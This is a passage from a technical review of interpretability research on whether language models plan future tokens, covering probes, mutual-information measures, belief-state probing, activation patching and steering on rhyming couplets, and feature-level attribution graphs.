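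Pochinkov and colleagues define planning at a given scale as the presence of decodable information about text at that scale before the model writes it. Any model that stays on topic meets this definition, because neighbouring paragraphs usually share a subject. A hidden state that only records what the document has been about therefore already contains a good deal of information about the next paragraph. The empty run and the runs with a few real tokens leave out the earlier text, so they can't show how much of the result comes from that text. A decoder given the previous paragraph as text would show this.

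A smaller test with Gemma-2-9B comes closer, because the subject changes at the blank line. Averaged over 20 pairs of subjects, the decoded text's similarity to the second subject was 0.12 before the line, 0.48 at the line and 0.65 after it. The model evidently encodes little about the next paragraph until it reaches the break, and Pochinkov and colleagues call it relatively myopic. Even the rise at the break may not require planning, because the instructions may have named both subjects, as they did in a companion experiment. In that case, the model only had to look up the second subject when it reached the break.

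### Mutual information instead of accuracy

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) consider probes too unreliable to measure how far ahead a model computes. A probe's score depends on what the hidden state contains, but also on what the probe can learn and how predictable the target is. If a probe scores 40% two tokens ahead and 20% ten tokens ahead, the state may contain less about the more distant token, or that token may be harder to predict.

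They used mutual information instead, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} .$$

If $A$ and $B$ are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, their mutual information is one bit when each determines the other and zero when they are independent.

Estimating mutual information requires counting how often pairs of values occur together, which is impossible with thousands of continuous dimensions. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders that compress a group of hidden states into one entry from a finite codebook. One code summarises all the prompt's hidden states below the final layer, and another summarises the final-layer state from which the model picks a given later token. The method uses states from every position in the prompt, whereas a look-ahead probe uses only one position.

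Ustaomeroglu and colleagues applied the method to models with the GPT-3 Small architecture. On strings from an artificial grammar, the information that the prompt's code shared with later states fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. The results were different when the model had to find a path through a graph from a list of its edges. On short paths, the prompt's code shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate node than with the choice of the first. On longer paths, the code stayed informative throughout the path. They compare this to a person working backwards from the goal.

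Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. When the model gave one correct path, the prompt's code also contained information about the other. The code shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long paths. Models trained to predict several tokens at once showed no consistent difference, although they solved more of the long paths (85% versus 60%).

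Mutual information avoids the supervised probe, but by design it ignores how easily a later layer can read the information, a weakness that matters more for this question. The prompt's hidden states are a function of its text, so they can't contain any information about the future that the text lacks. In path finding, the list of edges determines which paths are correct, so a code that merely summarised the edges would share information with every later node, even if the model worked out each node only when it got there. Computation makes facts that are implicit in the text easy for a later layer to read. Limiting a probe's power is a way to measure that accessibility.

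The compression step restores some of it, since a single code can't keep everything. But the autoencoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the hidden states, which may not be what helps the model later. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that their values can only be compared within one setting and do not measure planning directly. Running the same analysis on an untrained model's prompt states would be useful, because those states contain the edges but no solution.

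### Same next token, different future

In natural text, nobody knows exactly what a hidden state should contain. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training transformers on text generated by small random processes, for which they could calculate the best possible prediction.

One process they describe repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit, starting at an unknown point. After "01", the next token must be the random bit, so 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the token after that is always 0. After "10", there are two equally likely possibilities. If the 0 was the random bit, the next tokens are 0 and then 1. If the 1 was the random bit, the next tokens are 1 and then another random bit. So 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, just as they are after "01", but the token after that is 1 three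 times out of four instead of always 0.

The probability that an ideal observer would assign to each point in the cycle is called a belief state. The two histories have different belief states, and a model that kept only its next-token prediction would lose the difference. To find out what transformers keep, Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe from the hidden state $a$ to the belief state $b$:

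$$b\approx Wa+c .$$

The decisive test used a process that emits two random bits followed by their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token distribution. If the transformer stored only that distribution, the distances between its decoded states would match the distances between the distributions. They matched those poorly ($R^2$ = 0.31) and matched the distances between the true belief states much better ($R^2$ = 0.95). So the hidden states distinguish histories that have the same next-token distribution but different distributions over later tokens.

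The probe recovered the belief states well only when it received the hidden states of all layers at once. No single layer, including the last, was enough. An ordinary look-ahead probe reads one layer at a time, so it could have missed this information.

Shai and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a distinction irrelevant to the next token may matter for a later one, so a model that discards it will eventually predict worse. That argument is strong for recurrent networks, which must carry everything forward in one state. A transformer can instead recompute the belief state from the earlier tokens at each position, and they acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious. The separation may also be a by-product, since a model must estimate its position in the cycle even to predict the next token. The experiment shows that the information is present, under unusually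 good conditions, but not that the model pre-caches. The processes were also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens.

### Controls and the errors they prevent

We can't conclude much from a probe's accuracy until we know how accurate the same probe would be if the model had computed nothing about later tokens. Different controls estimate different versions of this baseline.

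| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Unigram and bigram baselines, which predict from word frequencies or from one preceding token | Treating common words and set phrases as evidence of look-ahead |
| Control task, in which the same probe learns arbitrary labels | Mistaking the probe's memory for the state's content |
| Untrained model with random weights | Attributing to training what any network passes on from its input |
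| Probe that receives only the text | Attributing to the model an inference that the probe makes from the text |
| Held-out topics | Mistaking remembered associations for a general signal |
| Target that the probe cannot compute | Attributing to the model a calculation that the probe did |

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word a fixed random label, so that "cat" might always be a 7, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model could not have encoded these random labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

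| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is marginally more accurate on the real task, but it learns nonsense labels nearly as well. When selectivity is this low, we can't tell from the probe's accuracy whether the information is present or missing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* also points out. The numbers come from ELMo, a language model older than today's transformers, but the same problem applies to probes for later tokens. A probe that recognises the current word can learn which words tend to follow it two or three places later, and its accuracy would then reflect the current token and what the probe has memorised.

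A control should assign arbitrary labels according to whatever shortcut the probe could use, which isn't always the identity of the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early positions than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the true labels among states at the same position, which preserved the differences in success rate between positions. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control. Probes for the remaining length of a response need a similar control, because position alone predicts much of it.

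Control tasks work less well when the decoder is the language model itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prompts that made a model label parts of speech. The same method reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. Other tests in the paper suggested that prompting was the most selective of the methods compared, but the control task suggested the opposite. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that a pretrained model can learn random labels whatever representation it is probing. Pal and colleagues' learned prompts also use the language model as the decoder, so inserting an unrelated hidden state would be a more useful control for them than arbitrary labels.

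The most important comparison for look-ahead is with a probe that receives only the text, which is also the hardest comparison to set up fairly. Later text depends on earlier text, so a powerful enough probe can predict later tokens from the earlier ones alone. A text-only probe as large as the language model may do as well as a probe on the hidden state, whatever the model has stored, while almost any hidden state will beat a probe that only counts words. It therefore makes sense to use the same kind of probe on both inputs, at several sizes, and report the size at which the hidden state stops having an advantage.

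An untrained model is a useful intermediate case. Its attention layers mix information from earlier positions, so its hidden states contain traces of the preceding text, but training has not organised them. Shai and colleagues made a similar comparison on a three-state process. They repeated their regression throughout training and found that the belief states became readable only gradually. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the decoded points all collapsed towards the centre. They also fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, with similar errors.

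Most studies split the data at random, which isn't enough if the same subjects appear in both the training and test sets. A probe trained on texts that mention Madison Square Garden can itself learn to associate hidden states about the arena with "York". Excluding all texts about New York from training, then testing the probe on them, would show whether it has found a signal that GPT-J uses for cities in general. The transfer tests by Dong and colleagues partly address this problem, since a different dataset has different prompts.

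The last control in the table is the strongest because it uses a target that the probe could not compute by itself. For a linear probe, the sine in the synthetic task by Wu and colleagues was such a target. XOR is another, since neither bit alone correlates with the result. Such targets are rare in natural text. Experimenters can build them into prompts, for instance by making a later word depend on whether two earlier facts agree, but then they are measuring a constructed task.

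### What a high or low score licenses

If a simple probe on the hidden state clearly beats the same probe on the text alone, including on new topics, we can reasonably conclude that the model has computed something about later text and left it in a readable form. This result isn't enough to call that computation a plan. The 2026 rhyme probes succeeded in many models that turned out not to depend on the decoded state, and in Gemma 2 the features that contributed most to look-ahead tended to be ones that mainly affect the next token.

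A low score supports weaker conclusions, because a probe can miss information that is present. The information may be spread over several layers, as in the XOR experiment, or stored at a position nobody probed. It may also be encoded nonlinearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer, built by hand to solve the XOR process perfectly, in which a linear probe does not find the belief states. The model may also store something other than a later token for use at later positions, as with induction heads. Finally, no decoder can predict later tokens perfectly, because the text several tokens ahead is partly random.

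A probe's failure to find a later word is more informative if the experimenter knows that the probe could have succeeded. One way to check this is to train a model on a task that forces it to store a particular later word, confirm that the probe recovers that word, and then apply the same kind of probe, with the same amount of training data, to ordinary text. If the probe recovers later words in the constructed task but not in ordinary text, the model probably doesn't store later words in that form when it processes ordinary text. It may still store other information that later predictions need, and finding that information requires changing the hidden state and seeing how the model's output changes.

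## Patching and steering hidden states across positions

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the state from another run. If the model then continues as it would have in the other run, the inserted state can cause that continuation. Rhyming couplets suit this test well because the first line sets the sound the second should end on, several words before the model writes that ending.

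### One couplet, two runs

In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui use pairs of prompts that differ in a single word. One prompt has the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the other has "fear" in place of "fright". Both then give the start of the second line, "and hoped that", and the model has to finish it. The experiment has five steps:

1. Run the model on the "fear" prompt and save its hidden states. This is the donor run.
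2. Start the model on the "fright" prompt. This is the clean run.
3. At one position, after one layer, replace the clean run's hidden state with the donor's state from the same place.
4. Let the model recompute everything that depends on this state and finish the line.
5. Check whether the line ends on a rhyme for "fear".

Repeating this at every layer and at several positions produces a grid in which each cell shows the share of lines that rhyme with the donor word. In one successful run, the line ended "someone would appear".

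We know the results for some cells before running the experiment. At the last word of the first line (the rhyme word), the hidden state before the first layer is just the vector for "fright", so replacing it turns one prompt into the other. The "appear" line came from a patch at layer 1, which is nearly the same thing. At the line break, a patch before the first layer changes nothing, because both prompts have the same token there. A patch after the last layer changes nothing at either position, because that output never enters the key-value cache.

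The informative cells lie in between. They show the layer at which the rhyme information reaches a position and the highest layer at which later positions still read it there. A patch loses its effect once later positions have read the original state in lower layers. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes this decline for a model's own yes-or-no answers, where a patch at the answer token had its full effect at the bottom of the stack and less in higher layers. A weaker effect in higher layers therefore doesn't mean that the position has lost the information.

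### One layer, every layer, or an added vector

Patching one layer leaves the lower layers unchanged, and the higher layers can still attend to the unpatched text, so a line-break state from the "fear" run may pick up "fright" again. Patching all layers at once prevents this, because it replaces every key and value that later positions could read at the line break. The keys and values for "fright" itself stay in the cache, where later positions can still read them.

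Patching all layers at the rhyme word gives the model exactly the states it would compute there if the word were "fear", because the text before the word is the same in both prompts. The resulting rate should match how often the model rhymes correctly on the donor prompt, which makes it a useful ceiling for the other cells.

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The usual vector is a difference of averages:

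$$h'=h+\alpha\,\big(\bar h^{(t)}-\bar h^{(s)}\big).$$

Here $\bar h^{(s)}$ is the average state, at a given layer and position, over many lines with the original rhyme, and $\bar h^{(t)}$ is the average over lines with the target rhyme. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the steering strength.

Suppose the first number in a hidden state encodes the rhyme and the second encodes the topic. The clean state is (2, 5), the donor's is (−2, 1), and the difference of averages is (−4, 0). Patching gives (−2, 1), so the topic changes too. Steering with $\alpha=1$ gives (−2, 5), which changes only the rhyme. Steering with $\alpha=1.5$ gives (−4, 5), where the rhyme number is twice as far from zero as in either run. Steering can isolate one property, but it can also push the model into states that no text produces. Using prompts that differ in one word also keeps patching from changing the topic, because the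 two runs then share nearly everything else.

### A rhyme that probes can read at the line break

Ma and Rui studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Before patching, they trained linear probes on one hidden state to predict the word the model would write at the end of a couplet's second line. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200.

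The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average. A probe at the line break predicted it far better than similar probes predicted the eighth token ahead in ordinary text, where they did no better than guessing common tokens. The comparison favours couplets, though, because a first line that ends in "fright" already rules out most words as the ending of the second.

Comparing positions within the couplet is more informative. In the largest model of every family, probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. If the model simply carried the rhyme from token to token, they would do about equally well at both positions. In Gemma-3, the difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

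These results don't show that the line break holds a guess at the coming word, because it may hold only a copy of "fright", from which a probe trained on a thousand couplets can learn to predict "night". Ma and Rui themselves warn that attention may carry the rhyme to the line break without any later computation using it there.

### Patching the line break works in one model

When Ma and Rui patched all layers at one position, the largest models gave very different results. The table shows how often the finished line rhymed with the donor word, and includes three smaller models for comparison.

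| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the hidden state at the line break often changes the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where the patch achieves about four fifths of the ceiling. A probe can also decode the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but replacing it there hardly ever changes how the line ends, so these models don't appear to use that information when they pick the rhyme.

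Patching the rhyme word worked in every model except the two smallest Qwen3 models, where it succeeded 1% and 15% of the time. Since this patch amounts to changing the word, their low rates mean they rarely rhyme at all, so we can't use them to find where a rhyme is stored.

Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time shows at which layers each position affects the rhyme. In the lower layers, only patches at the rhyme word change the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62 their effect drops sharply, while the effect of patches at the line break rises to a peak of 63% at layer 33 (95% interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this a handoff. The rise shows that the model can take the rhyme from the line break. The drop alone would be weak evidence of this, because any later position could have received information from the rhyme word by then.

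They also checked whether an arbitrary disturbance would produce these rhymes, by replacing the state at the rhyme word with either zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both controls gave rates near zero at every layer, compared with peaks of 96% for Gemma-3-27B and 90% for Qwen3-32B on the fright and fear pair. This confirms that the donor state must contain the right word, but they ran the controls only at the rhyme word, where success is least surprising, and not at the line break, where the same controls were needed.

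### A hundred completions from five pairs

The rates in the table and the peak of 63% at the line break each come from 100 completions, 20 for each of five prompt pairs. If the completions were independent, the peak would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.63\times0.37/100}=0.048$ and an interval from about 54% to 72%. But completions of the same prompt resemble each other. At layer 33, the rates for the five pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, so the rate depends strongly on the choice of couplet, and sampling more completions from the same five pairs wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

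Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for results that come in groups. If $s_{i,c}$ is result $i$ in group $c$, $\bar s$ the overall average and $n$ the number of results, then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\Big(SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The added term is positive when results in the same group tend to fall on the same side of the average. If all 20 completions of each prompt agreed, the 100 completions would give only as much information as five independent ones. Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

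Ma and Rui handled this by resampling whole pairs 10,000 times, which produced the interval from 48% to 78%. Pairs are the right unit to resample, but five are very few. Ignoring order, there are only 126 ways to draw five pairs from five with replacement, however many times the draw is repeated. If every pair scores zero, the interval has zero width, as happened at the line break in the 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models. That is far too narrow, because a patch that works on 45% of all couplets would still fail on all five in a random sample about one time in twenty.

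The intervals for patching all layers treat the completions as independent. Three Qwen3 models each have a rate of 7% at the line break, with an interval from 3% to 14%, although according to the caption only Gemma-3-27B's interval excludes zero. Seven rhymes out of 100 could all come from one pair, or from chance, so they are poor evidence that any model besides Gemma-3-27B uses the line break. Even Gemma-3-27B's weakest pair reached 40%, so its effect is large regardless of these details. The effect's exact size does depend on them, and reporting the peak across many layers tends to exaggerate it.

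### Five attention heads that carry the rhyme

If Gemma-3-27B takes the rhyme from the line break, something must have moved information about the rhyme there from the rhyme word. Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads responsible. Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word, and replaced the outputs of several together. Replacing up to three had almost no effect, but replacing the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of lines.

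This leaves open which input the heads got the rhyme from. Path patching narrows it down by letting a change travel only along a chosen route. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed the general method, and *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used a version of it on GPT-2 small, in which the other heads stay frozen while a change passes from a sender to a receiver. Ma and Rui used two stages:

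1. Run the "fright" prompt with the "fear" state at the rhyme word only, and save what the chosen heads write at the line break.
2. Run the unmodified "fright" prompt again and insert only those saved outputs.

In the second run, the rhyme word keeps its original states, so any influence of "fear" must have reached the line break through the chosen heads. Patching the five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, changed the rhyme in 57% of lines. Replacing the whole state at the best layer changed it in 63%, so the heads reproduced about 90% of that effect. Patching randomly chosen heads, heads that attend to the comma, or feed-forward outputs at the line break had no effect. These controls partly make up for the missing controls at the line break, because they show that it responds to particular inputs and not to disturbance in general.

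The 90% figure is uncertain. Five heads gave the best result of all the head counts tried, and the rate fell to 32% with fifteen. With only five prompt pairs, the interval for the recovered share extends above 100%. The location of the heads is more credible because it fits the layer where the handoff occurs.

### Steering 23 models towards a new rhyme

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses steering and covers more models, 23 in all, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It also tests whether a future rhyme affects the words that lead up to it.

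They divide planning into *forward planning*, in which the model forms a representation at an early position that encodes something about a later goal word, and *backward planning*, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", they wrote 85 lines for computing steering vectors and 20 for testing. They added a steering vector with $\alpha=1.5$ at a single position near the end of the first line. For each model and pair of rhymes, they picked the layer and position that worked best.

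Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model. In most, the steered model produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one. Steering also changed words in the middle of the second line. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma-2-9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

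To measure this backward effect, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply a last word. After a first line ending in "brick", a model might write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the words up to "every" lead towards "trick", the model should choose an "-ick" word unusually often even without "brick" in its input. All the models did so more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. The researchers also compared next-word probabilities with and without steering at each point in the line. By these measures too, larger models and models with instruction training generally showed stronger backward effects.

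Words that rhyme may also share a subject, which weakens the test. A line about the night is likely to lead to "light" or "bright" even if the model isn't aiming for a rhyme. The steering vectors may therefore encode some meaning as well as sound, though averaging over varied lines reduces this.

Steering toward a specific word was less effective than steering toward a rhyme. Steering between "night" and "light", which belong to the same rhyme family, changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. In models of these sizes, the hidden state seems to determine the sound of the ending more than the exact word.

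### An article that depends on the next noun

A second task by Maar and colleagues uses the fact that English requires "an" before "elephant" but "a" before "whale". They wrote questions that each suggest one noun, computed steering vectors between pairs of nouns, and added a vector near the end of the question. In all 23 models, this shifted the answers towards the other noun, though often only partly, and the articles changed to match. Because the article comes before the noun, they take this change as evidence of backward planning.

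The article alone is weak evidence that the model computed the noun in advance. Questions about elephants and questions about whales lead to different articles as well as different nouns, so the difference between their average hidden states may encode "an" versus "a" directly. The model could then produce the article without using the noun.

They tried to separate the two in Gemma-3-27B with arithmetic problems, such as how many keys remain if four of seven are lost. The answer begins "Now there", so the model must choose "is" or "are" before it gives the number. Steering in one direction changed the verb in 52.8% of cases but never the number, as if the vector carried only the grammar. Steering in the other direction changed each in about 9% of cases. On the keys problem, steering produced "is" 93% of the time and the wrong answer "1" 58% of the time. When they typed "is" into the prompt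 instead, the model never answered "1", so here the vector must have affected the number other than through the verb. This is the task's best evidence for a planned answer, but it comes from a single prompt.

### Where the two rhyme studies agree

The two studies largely agree. Both found that intervening at the rhyme word changes the later rhyme in many models, while intervening at the line break does so in Gemma-3-27B but not in Qwen or Llama models. Ma and Rui also repeated their experiment with steering vectors and found the same handoff from the rhyme word to the line break. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines at layers 30 to 40, well above the 63% from patching, perhaps because the steering multiplier exaggerates the difference between rhymes.

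Maar and colleagues found a strong line-break effect in one other model, Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Two of its attention heads retrieve the rhyme while the model generates the second line. Copying only these heads' outputs from steered runs into unsteered runs reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word in four couplets. Model size alone is a poor explanation for which models use the line break, since Gemma-2-9B can use it while the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B apparently don't.

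The two papers' conclusions differ much more than their data. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, starting from 1 billion parameters, whereas Ma and Rui find a causally active planning site in just one model. They disagree because they use different criteria for what counts as a plan. Steering the rhyme word in a low layer is close to changing the word in the input. A model would pass that test even if it didn't use the rhyme until the end of the second line and only then attended back to the first.

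The changes in the middle of the line are better evidence, because nothing would lead such a model to write "bathed in a golden" before "light". But it could still reread the rhyme word at each step of the second line and compute then which phrase would suit the ending. It would be looking ahead in the ordinary sense, but without having prepared anything at the end of the first line.

Two further studies suggest that these effects are weaker in other models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen steered Qwen3 models and changed the rhyme in those with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They then kept the words written under steering but switched the steering off before the last word. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the steered words were often not enough to keep the new rhyme. This is a harder test than deleting the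 first line, because the original rhyme word is still in the context. The steered words can make a rhyme more likely, as Maar and colleagues found, and still have less influence than the original rhyme word.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, patched the line break in Gemma 2 2B at every layer, again using prompts that differed only in the rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could be due to chance. The states did differ between the two prompts, so the line break encoded something about the preceding word. The model's lines matched their own rhyme only about 30% of the time, so even a perfect patch would have changed fewer than 400 of them, but 11 is still very low by comparison. However, the lines come from just seven pairings of prompts, and the statistical test treats them as independent, so Jacopin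 probably overstates the precision of the result.

Jacopin also objects that a multiplier of 1.5 isn't the same steering strength in every model, because the vectors' lengths range from 4 to 116. This is a fair warning about comparing strengths, but hidden states also differ in length between models, and a vector computed as a difference of averages is in its own model's units. The comparison should use each vector's length relative to the normal variation of that model's hidden states.

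### Why success and failure are both ambiguous

A successful patch shows that a state is sufficient to change the output under the conditions of the experiment. After a patch at the line break, Gemma-3-27B has "fright" stored at one position and "fear" two positions later, a conflict that ordinary text would not create. The line break may determine the output in this conflict even if the model relies mainly on the rhyme word when the two agree.

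Interventions can also produce states outside the range that a model normally encounters. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that all lie within a circle. If the circle has radius 1 and is centred on the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible states, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They measured similar departures in real models, including for interventions based on differences between averages. Many of these departures are harmless, but some can activate an otherwise dormant pathway and produce the expected behaviour by the wrong mechanism. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers dispute how common this is when they patch only part of a state. Replacing a whole state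 is safer in this respect because the donor state occurred naturally, even if it would never occur in its new surroundings.

An experimenter can test whether a state is necessary by damaging it and checking whether the original behaviour survives. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why damaging a state and restoring it can give different results. If a model needs both A and B, damaging either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one has no effect. If either A or B is enough, restoring one works, but damaging only one changes nothing. Gemma-3-27B seems to fit the second case, since Maar and colleagues found that it still rhymed well when they blocked attention to either the rhyme word or the line break alone.

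For the same reason, a failed patch doesn't prove that the model ignores a state. Suppose a model takes 60% of its evidence about the rhyme from the rhyme word and 40% from the line break. After a patch at the line break, "fright" still has the stronger support, by 0.6 to 0.4. If the model always outputs the option with more support, the patch changes no rhymes, even though the line break supplies 40% of the evidence. Other heads may also compensate when an experimenter disturbs one. The near-zero rates in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore rule out that the line break outweighs the rhyme word, but it may still contribute to the decision.

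Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a finer outcome measure, the difference between two logits (the scores that a model turns into probabilities), because it detects partial effects that don't change the chosen word. In the example above, it would show the lead of "fright" shrinking from 1 to 0.2. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that the choice of measure and of replacement can change the conclusions. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B may be an example. Intervening on each head alone left the rhyme unchanged, but a logit difference might have shown that every head contributed.

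Replacing a whole state also transfers everything that differs between the two runs. At the line break, that could be the word "fear", the sound it ends on, or a candidate rhyme such as "appear". The first two record what the model has already read, like the record an induction head uses, and only a candidate would be a guess about the future. All three would change the rhyme in the same way. The path-patching result fits a copied record particularly well, since three of the five heads attend almost entirely to the rhyme word, but later layers at the line break could still turn that record into a candidate. To tell these apart, researchers need to find the part of the state that represents a particular word and change only that, as Anthropic's researchers tried to do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

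## Following individual features for a planned word

Researchers have to find the part of a hidden state that represents "rabbit" before they can change only that part. They can use sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which express the hidden state vector as a sum of features that people can often recognise. The vector's individual entries don't help much, because most respond to many unrelated things.

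### From a hidden state to a list of features

A sparse autoencoder, which Rofin and colleagues used on Gemma 2, learns a large set of directions. It is trained to rebuild the hidden state accurately while using few directions at once. Suppose "rabbit" has the direction (1, 0, 1) and "end of line" has (0, 1, 0). The state (2, 3, 2) is then 2 units of "rabbit" plus 3 units of "end of line", and removing "rabbit" leaves (0, 3, 0).

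A transcoder imitates a computation instead of a state. It reads the input $h$ of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output $y$:

$$z=f(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat y=W_{dec}\,z+b_{dec}.$$

The list $z$ holds the features, and $f$ sets most of them to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{enc}$), which determines when the feature becomes active, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{dec}$), which the feature adds to the hidden state.

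In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a variant called a cross-layer transcoder on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each of its features reads from one layer but can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. The largest version has 30 million features.

Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens that its decoder vector makes more likely, so a label such as "rabbit" is their interpretation of the feature.

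### How an attribution graph connects positions

An attribution graph shows which features led to one output on one prompt. To build it, the program replaces each feed-forward layer's output with the transcoder's prediction and adds back the difference between the prediction and the real output. These differences, called "error nodes", can't be interpreted, but they keep the totals correct. The program also holds the attention weights, and the scaling factors that normalise the hidden states, at their values for that prompt. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, word vectors and error nodes.

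For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at a later position $i$, the contribution through one attention head is, apart from the scaling factors,

$$A_{s\to t}=z_s\;a_{ij}\;\big(e_t^{\top}W d_s\big).$$

Here $z_s$ is the source's activation, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $d_s$ is the source's decoder vector. The head applies the matrix $W$ to the information it moves, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The full edge is the sum of all such routes.

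Suppose a "rabbit" feature at a line break has an activation of 4, a later position attends to it with a weight of 0.5, and the term in brackets is 0.6. The edge to a "say rabbit" feature at the later position is then 1.2. If an error node adds 0.5 and another feature subtracts 0.2, the total is 1.5, most of which comes from the line break.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. According to Ameisen and colleagues, this typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains about a fifth less of the model's behavior. Researchers then group similar features by hand. The graph describes the substitute model, so they test it by changing the same features in the original model.

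### "Rabbit" before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked for a couplet. The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, choosing "rabbit" only when it reached the last word, because it fit both the rhyme and the subject.

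The graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the line break. Features for the sound of "grab it" fed features at the line break for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These fed "say rabbit" features just before the model wrote the word.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line on "habit". This is more specific than patching the whole line-break state, which also transfers the previous word and its sound. If that state held only the sound, it would have no separate "rabbit" features to suppress. But suppression alone might only stop the model from choosing "rabbit" at the end of the line, so that it picks the next-best rhyme instead.

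The words before the rhyme are evidence that the "rabbit" features do more than rule out words. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features at the line break promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit", so the suppression changed the middle of the line as well as the rhyme.

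The researchers also tested whether the position matters. They suppressed both candidates and added a "green" feature from another poem, trying this at one token after another. This changed the final word only at the line break. If the "green" feature had simply pushed the model strongly towards a topic, it should have had some effect at other tokens too.

In a larger test, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in 25 randomly chosen poems and let the model write the whole second line. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was injected and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when "rabbit" was injected. In both cases the injected word overrode the rhyme, but the model still wrote a sensible line leading to it.

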